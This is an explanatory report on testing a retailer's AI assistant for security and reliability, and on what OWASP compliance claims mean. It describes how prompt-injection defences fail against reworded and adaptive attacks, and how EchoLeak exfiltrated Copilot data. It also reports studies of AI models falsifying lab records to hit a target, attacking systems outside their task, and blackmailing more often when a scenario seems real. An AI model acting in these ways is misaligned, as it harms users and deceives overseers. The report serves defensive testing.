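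According to their analysis, the method can fail if the scores stop following a straight line beyond the range of the test, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. If one customer message in 10,000 contains a photo with hidden instructions, a sample of 100 will almost certainly have none, and the line will describe only the other messages. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks, fixed in advance, for deciding whether to trust an estimate of this kind.

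The small probabilities are also hard to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When asked once, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When each request was tried 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Some of those successes may be judging errors, which build up over so many attempts. To avoid such long runs, the researchers modified each model to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give each answer. This technique, called importance sampling, gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead adapts a technique from physics for the same purpose, and its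 estimates could also be used in the forecasts.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised that chance for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. They also accurately forecast the worst results for unseen queries, but under easy conditions. The unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and a random split put different wordings of the same requests in both.

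The retailer could not use their importance sampling on a rented model, because it requires access to the model's internal values. It could estimate elicitation probabilities by repeating each attack, but if every attempt fails, every estimate is zero and there is no line to extend. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when fewer than ten queries produced any successes, so they sampled 500 answers per query instead of 100. A cheaper option is to count how often each attack makes the model request an improper refund, even if the refund service rejects it. In the earlier test with planted product answers, the model made such requests in 12 of 100 attempts. A forecast based on those requests would estimate how often attacks will make the model request improper refunds, but the retailer would still have to test separately whether the refund service stops the payments.

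## When does a pass stop holding?

Repeating the same attacks gives the retailer a better estimate of how often those attacks work on one version of its assistant. The estimate no longer applies if someone rewords the attacks or adapts them to the defences, or if the retailer changes the assistant. It also never covered failures that arise in ways nobody tested.

### Rewording the same attacks

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) measured which defences stop which OWASP risks, and then how well those defences work against new wording. The first targets were four small programs that imitate the interface of an LLM application but contain no model. One has no defences. Another has only a refusal filter, which searches each message for eight known attack patterns. A third has only budget controls, which cap the length of answers, allow only one model and limit requests to five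 per second. The last has both, and also requires a login for its list of tools and removes passwords and personal data from text.

A scanner sent 17 attacks from five categories of the 2025 list. The table shows the number of findings, and one attack can produce several because the scanner tries it in more than one place. Ten repetitions gave identical counts.

| 2025 category | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
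|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget column looks better than it should because the scanner sent its attacks in quick succession from one address, so the limit of five requests per second cut off many of them before they could work. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would not reach that limit. As Maiorano points out, a team that later relaxed the limit for its heaviest users could bring back a leak it had never noticed.

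For the rewording test, Maiorano took a larger set of 60 attacks, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five new versions of each, and sent them slowly enough to stay under the limit. The refusal filter blocked six of the 60 originals (10 percent) and five of the 300 new versions (under 2 percent). The share it blocked fell from 20 percent (four of 20) to 5 percent (five of 100) for prompt injection, and from 25 percent (two of eight) to zero (none of 40) for system prompt leakage.

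The larger drop in the filter's block rate came before any attacks were reworded. The filter stopped all six prompt injection attacks in the first set but only four of the 20 in the larger one. Its eight patterns match most of the attack types in the first set, so the perfect result in the table mainly shows that the filter and the test covered the same attacks. A retailer that buys a filter and a scanner built from the same public list could get a similar result.

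The size of the drop is uncertain. With only 20 original prompt injections, the 95 percent interval for the filter's block rate before rewording runs from 8 to 42 percent. Maiorano also tested significance as if the new versions were independent, although each group of five came from one original. One model wrote all 300 new versions, and Maiorano checked only 15 of them for whether they kept the original aim. The study leaves out the other five categories because its small programs have no training data, search index or similar parts to attack. Maiorano still treats the drop as a lower bound, because a determined attacker would probably do better than a single round of rewording.

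Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter, found identical block rates, and concluded that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. But a message counted as blocked only if the application returned an error or the filter's fixed refusal phrase, so the test would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently.

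The paper also reports that budget controls withstand rewording. In the slow test, they blocked none of the originals and none of the reworded versions, so rewording could not have lowered their block rate. A better reason to trust them is that a spending cap counts tokens, whatever the message is about.

Changing how an attack is presented can affect its success far more than it did here. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which presenting one data-leak attack differently raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0 to as much as 100 percent. The retailer should therefore reword each of its most serious attacks many times and report how many of the original attacks succeeded in at least one version.

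### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next one, whereas a program that rewords attacks in advance can't build on the versions that nearly worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90 percent, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

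*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for AI agents against indirect prompt injection and found the same problem, though usually to a lesser degree. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The fixed attack comes with the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
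| PIGuard | Filters the text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters the text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters the text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A team that used PIGuard and tested it only with the fixed attack would have passed. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

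Sometimes the defence had little to do with the low score. With no defence in place, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases, so even a useless filter would have looked almost perfect. The retailer can check for this by switching its filter off and repeating the run. If the attacks still fail, the low score is not evidence that the filter works.

Defences that limit what an agent may do generally held up better. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the adaptive attack's success rate at or below 11 percent for every type of request. Progent and ROPE reduced ordinary performance by at most seven percentage points, while DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2 to 45.6 percent. A fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall but reduced ordinary performance the most on four of the five models. These defences don't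 have to recognise an attack, but they depend on a clear definition of what the agent is supposed to do.

That requirement is harder to meet when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three kinds: those that gave every detail, those that named an action but left details such as the amount to a document, and those that told the agent to do whatever a document said. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases for the third kind, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2 percent of cases when the user left the action open and 17.3 percent when the user specified everything.

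Test questions tend to be precise, because precise questions are easier to score. The retailer's testers might ask for the delivery date of one order, while a real customer writes, "Please sort out whatever the courier's email says." The test run would then understate the risk from planted text.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that an application is robust either, because the attacker may never have had a success to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, describes attacking the trained models with an adaptive tool. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool had no successes. The researchers left those runs out of their results and wrote that a failed run of this kind is not evidence of robustness. A positive control, such as a copy of the application with a known weakness, would show whether the retailer's tool works.

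A general attacker can also overlook a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model survived in only 36 percent. This suggests that the unrestricted attacker spent most of its attempts on other techniques.

Few people trying to get a free pair of shoes will work as hard as a research team. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large amounts of computing power, and they still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. A test with fixed attacks therefore gives a fair indication of how the application will handle a customer who copies a prompt from a forum. But a skilled attacker can post a new method on the same forum, and the retailer's risk may then change suddenly.

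### Changes after the test

The retailer's assistant can also become less safe even if attackers don't change their methods. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may weaken after a model update or after new documents enter the search index, and recommends treating model updates as security events.

A retailer that rents its model may not know when the supplier has updated it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a supplier can change a hosted model, its safety rules or the servers that run it without changing the version name or web address. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023, with no change of version. It also cites routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests. The GPT-4 result measures usefulness,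 not safety, and a model can fail that test just by adding text around good code. A small format change could still matter to the retailer if a filter expects refund requests to look a certain way.

When the retailer chooses to upgrade, the newer model is often but not always safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate of serious rule-breaking rose in four families and fell in five. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested Google's Gemma family and found that attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent on Gemma 4. Each figure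 comes from only three runs, but Gemma 3 had the worst result in all three.

A pass can stop holding partly because a new model is more capable than the one tested. According to *JailMeter*, smaller models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks because they cannot follow the instructions. If a retailer replaces a small model with a large one, an attack that used to produce nonsense might now produce a refund request.

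An average can also hide a weakness that remains after an upgrade. In the Gemma experiments, cybercrime attacks were the most successful category against the first three generations but almost never succeeded against the fourth. Misinformation attacks still succeeded 52.8 percent of the time against Gemma 4, the safest model overall.

The obvious precaution is to keep every attack that has worked and repeat them all after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed test set of this kind, including ordinary tasks and past failures. Under this framework, the team runs the set whenever the supplier, model version, prompt templates or ranking of search results changes, and after any major change to the documents. The team compares the new results with the old ones using the same judges, and looks for broken rules rather than changed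 wording.

A fixed set of attacks is good for showing whether an old fault has come back, but it is a poor way to judge a new model. In the Gemma study, attacks that produced harmful content in one generation of the model did so in another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time, yet Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 to attacks developed against it. If the retailer has 50 attacks that worked on its old model, between one and four of them would work on the new one at those rates. That drop of more than 90 percent would not mean the risk had fallen by as much, so the retailer's testers or tools also need to develop fresh attacks on the new model.

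A modest change in training can alter which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models were to each of 3,212 harmful prompts. For two models that shared a training recipe, the correlation between their vulnerabilities averaged about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers kept the training run and changed only the safety examples, the correlation was 0.256 lower than for matching models trained on one of the standard sets of safety examples. Almost all of this drop came from one of the two prompt collections, WildJailbreak. On jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was slightly higher. A retailer that tested with only the human-written jailbreaks would have concluded that the new safety examples barely mattered.

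Training a model to resist injections by one route can make it more vulnerable by another. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions in text pasted by users. The retailer's customers often paste emails from the courier. If the retailer planted test injections only in order records, its results after such training would show an improvement and miss the greater risk from pasted emails.

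The retailer can also change the assistant's behaviour without modifying the model. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared 11 models with and without retrieved documents. They found that retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the model is safe on its own and the documents are harmless. Some existing red-teaming methods were also less effective against models with retrieval, so a low attack success rate on those models may partly reflect weaker attacks. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built to examine this result more closely, calls the evidence compelling but questions how studies define an unsafe answer, since many count any answer to a harmful question as unsafe and any refusal as safe. Adding 500 supplier manuals to the index is still a reason for the retailer to test again.

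A change can invalidate some test results and leave others valid. If the retailer switches models but leaves the refund service alone, its direct tests of the service still apply because they never involved the model, but its chat tests no longer do. If it adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the old refund results may still hold, but nobody has yet tested whether a planted instruction can redirect a parcel. Recording which component each test depends on would show the retailer which tests to repeat after a change.

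### EchoLeak

Some attacks succeed after a pass, even if nothing has changed since, because they use routes the tests never covered. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, their attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email, the instructions lead Copilot to put confidential text into an image address. The employee's browser then sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it.

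Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) caused Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026), and the leak depended on Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026). A run limited to attacks typed into the chat window, or one that collected Copilot's answers as plain text, would have missed the leak.

A more careful test could also have missed EchoLeak. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, and restricted the addresses from which the page could load images. A tester who tried loading an image from an unapproved server would have seen it blocked and might have recorded a pass. EchoLeak used an address on Microsoft's approved list that belonged to a service that fetched outside content on request.

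The test would therefore have needed an email from an outside account, an ordinary question from the recipient and a real browser. The testers would also have had to list every approved address and check whether any could pass data to a server outside the company. Testing each control separately would not have been enough, because the attack depended on gaps in all of them at once. The retailer's chat window is simpler, but the retailer should also check whether any image service it has approved could pass data to an outside server.

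### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

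This was Misinformation (LLM07:2026), and there was no attacker. The test that would have caught it was an ordinary question about the fare.

A small sample of popular questions might still have missed it, since most customers ask about baggage and delays. A better method is to write at least one question for every rule in the policy and to specify whether the customer has already travelled, because this policy depended on that. The judge also has to fail a wrong answer that links to the right page. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link, and the tribunal rejected that argument.

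The chatbot may not have used a large language model. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked. Whether it did makes little difference to the test, although a modern model can express a wrong answer more fluently.

### Mercor and LiteLLM

OWASP's exploit round-up for the first quarter of 2026 includes a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the breach was linked to compromised versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting applications to different models. The breach raised fears that attackers had obtained information about contractors and about how major AI laboratories prepare their training data, and Meta paused its work with Mercor.

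The closest category is Supply Chain (LLM04:2026). Chat messages would not have exposed the problem, so the team would have needed to check its components and build process. It would also have needed to know which passwords and data LiteLLM could read.

Timing matters more here than in the other two cases. A company could have passed that component check in December and automatically downloaded the bad version a few months later. Checking signatures would not help if attackers had stolen the tool maintainers' publishing credentials. Pinning the approved version and waiting before accepting a new one would give others time to discover the problem. A red team can test the delay by timing how long a harmless update takes to reach the live application.

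OWASP says the round-up is not meant to be exhaustive, so it can't show how often such breaches happen. It also includes incidents that no application test could have prevented. In the largest, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies and expose about 150 GB of tax and voter data. According to Claw Times, OWASP's labels for that incident include Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure. But the attackers were the ones using the AI tools, so an agency that had tested its own chatbot for both categories would have been no safer.

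### Failures without an attacker

Moffatt's question was harmless, and the answer did harm only when he relied on it. But an application with tools can do damage directly while carrying out an ordinary task. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 tasks in which the honest result would miss a target. In one task, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and recorded the changes as corrections.

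Each task had two versions, one with instructions that required the result and one with instructions that only mentioned how much depended on it. Four models judged every run, and a run counted as a failure if the median judge considered the violation serious and intentional. Most of the 12 models failed in at least 25 percent of runs, with rates ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20.

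A direct demand did not always lead to more failures. GPT-5.5 failed in 25.0 percent of runs when the instructions only mentioned the target and 17.5 percent when they demanded it. Some models condemned their own actions when the researchers later asked them to judge what they had done, so the failures didn't always come from an inability to recognise the rule. Asking the retailer's assistant whether it is wrong to refund unreturned shoes would therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether it refunds them.

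The researchers deliberately left loopholes in the tasks, and they say the results do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use. Claude Opus 4.7's observed failure rate was zero, but with only 40 different tasks, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8 percent. The retailer could easily create similar pressure by accident. If the system prompt asks the assistant to resolve 95 percent of complaints on the same day, the assistant might pay improper refunds or mark unresolved complaints as closed. A tester can give it a day's worth of realistic complaints, only 80 percent of which can be resolved legitimately, then check the ledger and the complaint records.

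In a more serious example, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent. The targets were simulated, and the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's safety filters for cyberattacks switched off, so Astra's figure doesn't describe the product customers use.

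The retailer's assistant has no tools for attacking other companies' software, but an agent that writes and installs code might. Testers would have to give such an agent legitimate work and record every system it contacts, including those unrelated to the task. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the job could pass a run in which the agent also carried out an attack. The gap between the two OpenAI models also suggests that an old test result may not hold after such an agent is upgraded.

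### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because the situation looks like a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), models read a fictional company's emails and had a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an employee. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

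The comparison doesn't prove that the conclusion caused the behaviour, because something else could have differed between the two groups of runs. The scenario is also very different from an ordinary customer request, such as returning shoes. Still, a staging copy of an application often has customers called Test One and Test Two, orders for exactly £1 and no activity between attacks. If the model treats these as signs of a test and becomes more careful, the live assistant will fail more often than the test run suggests.

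The retailer can check by running the same tests twice, once with obviously artificial records and once with realistic names, prices and dates, mixed in with ordinary requests. If the assistant pays more improper refunds in the second run, the first result was too favourable. If the results match, recognition may still have affected both, since the model could have noticed some other clue. Sending requests straight to the refund service avoids the problem, because the service applies the same checks to real and fake customers.

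## What does compliance with the OWASP list mean?

Suppose a software supplier offers the retailer a ready-made assistant that it calls "OWASP compliant". The phrase has no official meaning. OWASP presents the 2026 list as a guide with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations, and the list has no pass mark or audit procedure. According to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the 2025 edition imposed no rules or certification requirements either.

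OWASP does not issue certificates either. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, a page about its standard for software supply chains, states that the organisation "does not certify any vendors, verifiers or software". Other firms may sell assessments against that standard as long as they don't claim official OWASP certification. The supplier's phrase can therefore only mean that somebody chose some tests, ran them and was satisfied with the results. The retailer has to find out who did the testing and which tests they ran.

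### How a tool produces an OWASP report

The supplier may well have used a tool with an OWASP preset, a single setting that turns the list into a set of tests. Promptfoo's preset produces a report card listing the vulnerabilities found and their severities. Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list still used the 2025 numbering in September 2026. The table shows the tests the guide describes under each identifier, with a question the retailer would still have after a pass.

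| Identifier | Tests in the guide | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | Harmful or off-limits requests, wrapped in known jailbreaks | Does an instruction in a delivery note work? |
| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Requests for personal data, made directly, by deception, across sessions and through databases | Do addresses leak into logs? |
| LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | The same tests on two model versions; a scan of model files | Can an altered software package reach the live application? |
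| LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | Prompts that look for harmful, biased or invented answers | Does the model have a backdoor that waits for a trigger? |
| LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling | A check that an answer contains no script tag | Does the chat window load images from any address? |
| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | Prompts that push the assistant beyond its role or permissions | Does the refund service enforce the £100 cap itself? |
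| LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | Attempts to extract the system prompt | Do tool descriptions leak? |
| LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Requests for forbidden data, indirect injections, poisoned documents | Can a thief reconstruct text from stored embeddings? |
| LLM09:2025 Misinformation | Requests with false premises; questions with known answers | Does other software act on a false answer? |
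| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | A request for endless repetition; repeated requests to check rate limits | Does the spending cap work? |

The tests are weak for supply chain, poisoning, output handling and unbounded consumption. A retailer that rents its model has no model files to scan for supply chain risks. Promptfoo acknowledges that it can only help detect the effects of poisoning. The script-tag check examines only what the model wrote, not what the receiving program does with it. In the guide's example for unbounded consumption, a reply passes if it is shorter than 1,000 characters, so a one-line reply to the £4 question in the earlier cost example could pass.

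The ten results also share evidence. The overreliance test checks whether the model accepts a user's false assumptions, and the guide's example settings use it under poisoning, excessive agency and misinformation. A good result on this test can therefore improve three rows of the report. Indirect injection appears under vector weaknesses, and the team has to specify which field carries untrusted text. A pass beside LLM01:2025 (prompt injection) is therefore not enough to show that anyone planted an instruction in a document.

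A grader determines which answers pass, and the customer can adjust it. *OWASP Red Teaming*, Sauter's introduction on Promptfoo's website, shows how to give the grader sample answers with the correct verdicts, such as a refusal that passes and a message confirming a flight booking that fails. The retailer could use this feature to explain its 30-day rule, which would make the grader much more useful, but a supplier in a hurry could use it to have awkward results marked as passes. Two reports from the same tool may therefore be based on different standards, so a buyer should ask for the grader's instructions along with the results.

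DeepTeam is simpler. According to Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the tool's package page, a language model gives each answer a score of 0 or 1 and a reason. The result for each vulnerability is:

pass rate = answers that score 1 / all answers scored

The page gives no minimum pass rate. In a test for leaks of personal data, even a 95 percent pass rate could mean that the assistant revealed an address in one of every 20 attempts.

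DeepTeam's OWASP preset also follows the 2025 list and automatically chooses tests for its categories. The package page lists dozens of tests, but none for training-data poisoning or runaway costs. The closest to a supply-chain test checks for corrupted tool descriptions. In the basic setup, the tool only exchanges text with the application, so the judge does not see the payments ledger. The placeholder application in the instructions refuses every request, so it would probably get a very high pass rate despite being useless to customers.

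Confident AI says testers don't need to define the system they are attacking, because malicious users won't define it either. But an attacker can read the 30-day rule on the retailer's returns page before starting a chat, so a test written without that rule may use less information than an ordinary customer has.

The number of tests matters as much as their subject. In one of Promptfoo's example settings, a plugin generates ten tests. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, ten independent failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. A report that shows only a green tick omits this figure.

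One test run can also produce several kinds of "compliance". By default, Promptfoo's report includes every framework the tool supports, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law. A retailer that wanted only an OWASP test could receive a report with headings for all of them. These headings sort the same results in different ways and add no tests.

### Old reports under new numbers

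Eight of the ten identifiers changed meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Suppose the supplier's report uses the 2025 numbering without giving the year, and lists "LLM06: passed" and "LLM10: not tested". These entries mean that the assistant passed its tests for excessive agency and that nobody tested unbounded consumption. A manager who looks up the numbers in the 2026 list will conclude that costs are under control and that output handling needs work. The developers may then spend a week on output handling while the monthly bill still has no cap.

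This mix-up has already happened in print. Cyber Security News, in an article about the 2026 edition, labels Unbounded Consumption LLM10, its old number.

Translating the old entry numbers into the new ones solves only part of the problem, because some entries now cover more. Promptfoo's test for system prompt leakage needs a copy of the system prompt to detect leaks, so a pass supports a claim about that prompt but not about the tool descriptions and retrieved policies that Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) also covers. Prompt Injection kept its name and number, but an old text-only pass does not cover the photos that customers send. The retailer can reuse the old evidence if it refiles each test individually and leaves gaps where the new entry covers more than the test did.

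### A standard with checkable requirements

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is much closer than the LLM Top 10 to what people imagine when they hear "compliant", because it lists requirements that an assessor can check one by one. According to OWASP, the latest stable version is 1.0, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and version 1.01 is in development. OWASP presents AISVS as the source of detailed controls against the risks on the Top 10.

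Requirement C9.4.3, for example, reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the passwords or keys the retailer's assistant uses to log in to other systems. An assessor can ask for the schedule and compare it with the log of key changes. Two assessors should reach the same answer, but they might easily disagree about whether the assistant has "excessive agency". For each requirement, a companion wiki lists the threat, the audit steps and the evidence to collect. It also records open research questions and rates how mature the available tools are.

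Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Level 2 fits the retailer's assistant, which faces customers and processes personal data.

The standard also covers parts of the application that chat-based tests miss. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists requirements for spending and loop limits on agents, human approval of high-impact actions and a way to shut the system down. In support of the standard, Beard argues that policies and risk registers do not prove that controls work, so security managers need technical evidence. The point is fair, although Beard works for LRQA, which sells such assurance.

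An application can meet a requirement but remain vulnerable to attack. The retailer could change the assistant's keys every month and still lose money to a planted instruction. A total such as "180 of 191 requirements met" is hard to interpret, because the missing 11 might include the check on who may receive a refund. OWASP doesn't certify anyone, so a supplier that claims "AISVS Level 2" is reporting its own opinion or an assessor's.

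The AISVS has a practical advantage for contracts because OWASP locks each release and asks people to put the version before the identifier, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. A contract that cites requirements this way will mean the same thing after the next edition comes out.

### What a mapping can show

An appendix to the 2026 list maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, these are MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and list of software weaknesses (CWE); NIST AI 600-1 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework; the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix; and three other OWASP documents. The appendix replaces the links that used to follow each entry and lists the version used for each framework.

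This saves work. If the retailer's risk manager already keeps a register based on NIST AI 600-1, the appendix shows where to file a finding about prompt injection, and the testers don't have to learn NIST's vocabulary.

But a match in the appendix, like one in the OWASP crosswalk described earlier, means only that two topics are related. A legal duty applies to particular people and systems, and may require a certain level of performance, records of the work or ongoing checks after release. For example, two documents can both cover data poisoning while only one requires a company to address it.

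For example, OWASP results overlap with Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act but don't establish compliance with either. Openlayer's *OWASP LLM Security Testing* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing, claims that the results map directly to both articles. Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs, where appropriate, but it also requires suitable accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life, which a security scan does not establish. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance for the system's purpose. The OWASP list contains no thresholds, so an OWASP report alone does not satisfy Article 9.

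Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The OWASP list is not one of these standards, so following it does not give a system that presumption.

### What the law and management standards ask about testing

Much of the AI Act's testing regime would not apply to the retailer's refund assistant. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for screening job applicants and AI safety components in certain regulated products, but probably not refund chatbots. The article's duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The retailer would still normally have to tell European customers that they are talking to a machine. If it built a similar assistant to rank applicants for warehouse jobs,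 Article 15 would probably apply.

An EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A compliance report that still gives August 2026 as the deadline is out of date.

Article 55 is the part of the Act that explicitly requires adversarial testing, and it has applied since August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the developers of the most powerful models. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial tests. The retailer's model supplier may have this duty, but its tests would concern large-scale dangers from the model, so they would not show whether the retailer's assistant pays improper refunds.

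The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and open to any organisation. Under its "Measure" function, organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, but they choose the methods and decide which results are acceptable. NIST AI 600-1, which applies the framework to generative AI, adds that the quality of red-teaming depends on the testers' background and expertise (quoted in Sauter). An organisation can report the results of an unattended scan under a NIST heading without following that advice.

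ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and independent auditors can certify an organisation against it. An organisation that follows the standard defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and keeps evidence that it did so. The certificate covers the management system, so a company could follow an excellent process faithfully and still release an assistant with a flaw that its tests missed.

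| Document | Who has to follow it | What it asks about testing | Does it apply to the refund assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9 adds tests against thresholds set in advance | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | Only to the model's supplier, if at all |
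| NIST AI RMF | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Evaluate and document security and resilience | If the retailer adopts it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification or whose customers demand it | Define, carry out and record verification and validation | If the retailer's certificate covers the assistant |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Nothing binding | As guidance |

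A contract can change the last column. If the retailer promises a payment company that it will test against the OWASP list every year, it has a contractual duty to do so. But the two companies may disagree about whether the retailer has kept its promise unless the contract also states the edition, the tests and the acceptable results.

### Judging the companies that do the testing

Anyone can issue an OWASP report, so its value depends heavily on who wrote it. In February 2026 OWASP published criteria for choosing red-teaming suppliers and tools. They distinguish simple systems, such as chatbots that search documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools or work with other agents. The criteria also cover how realistic the supplier's threat models are, how rigorously it evaluates results and how it handles governance. The retailer's assistant can issue refunds, so it counts as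 an advanced system. A supplier whose examples all show chatbots writing offensive text would be a poor match, even if it advertises coverage of many OWASP categories.

Buyers also need to consider the supplier's incentives. A firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to deliver a clean report, while one that also sells protection has a reason to find problems. DeepTeam's package page, for instance, recommends the tool's own guardrails for vulnerabilities that its tests uncover. Those guardrails may work well, but the retailer should have someone else test them, or at least use attacks and a judge that the supplier did not choose.

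Promptfoo has a more unusual conflict of interest. OpenAI has bought it. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to its code repository, and *Promptfoo*, a blog post by the developer Kim, dates the purchase to March 2026. OpenAI's documentation page *Red teaming* recommends Promptfoo to developers and offers large customers a managed red-teaming service, but it does not mention the purchase.

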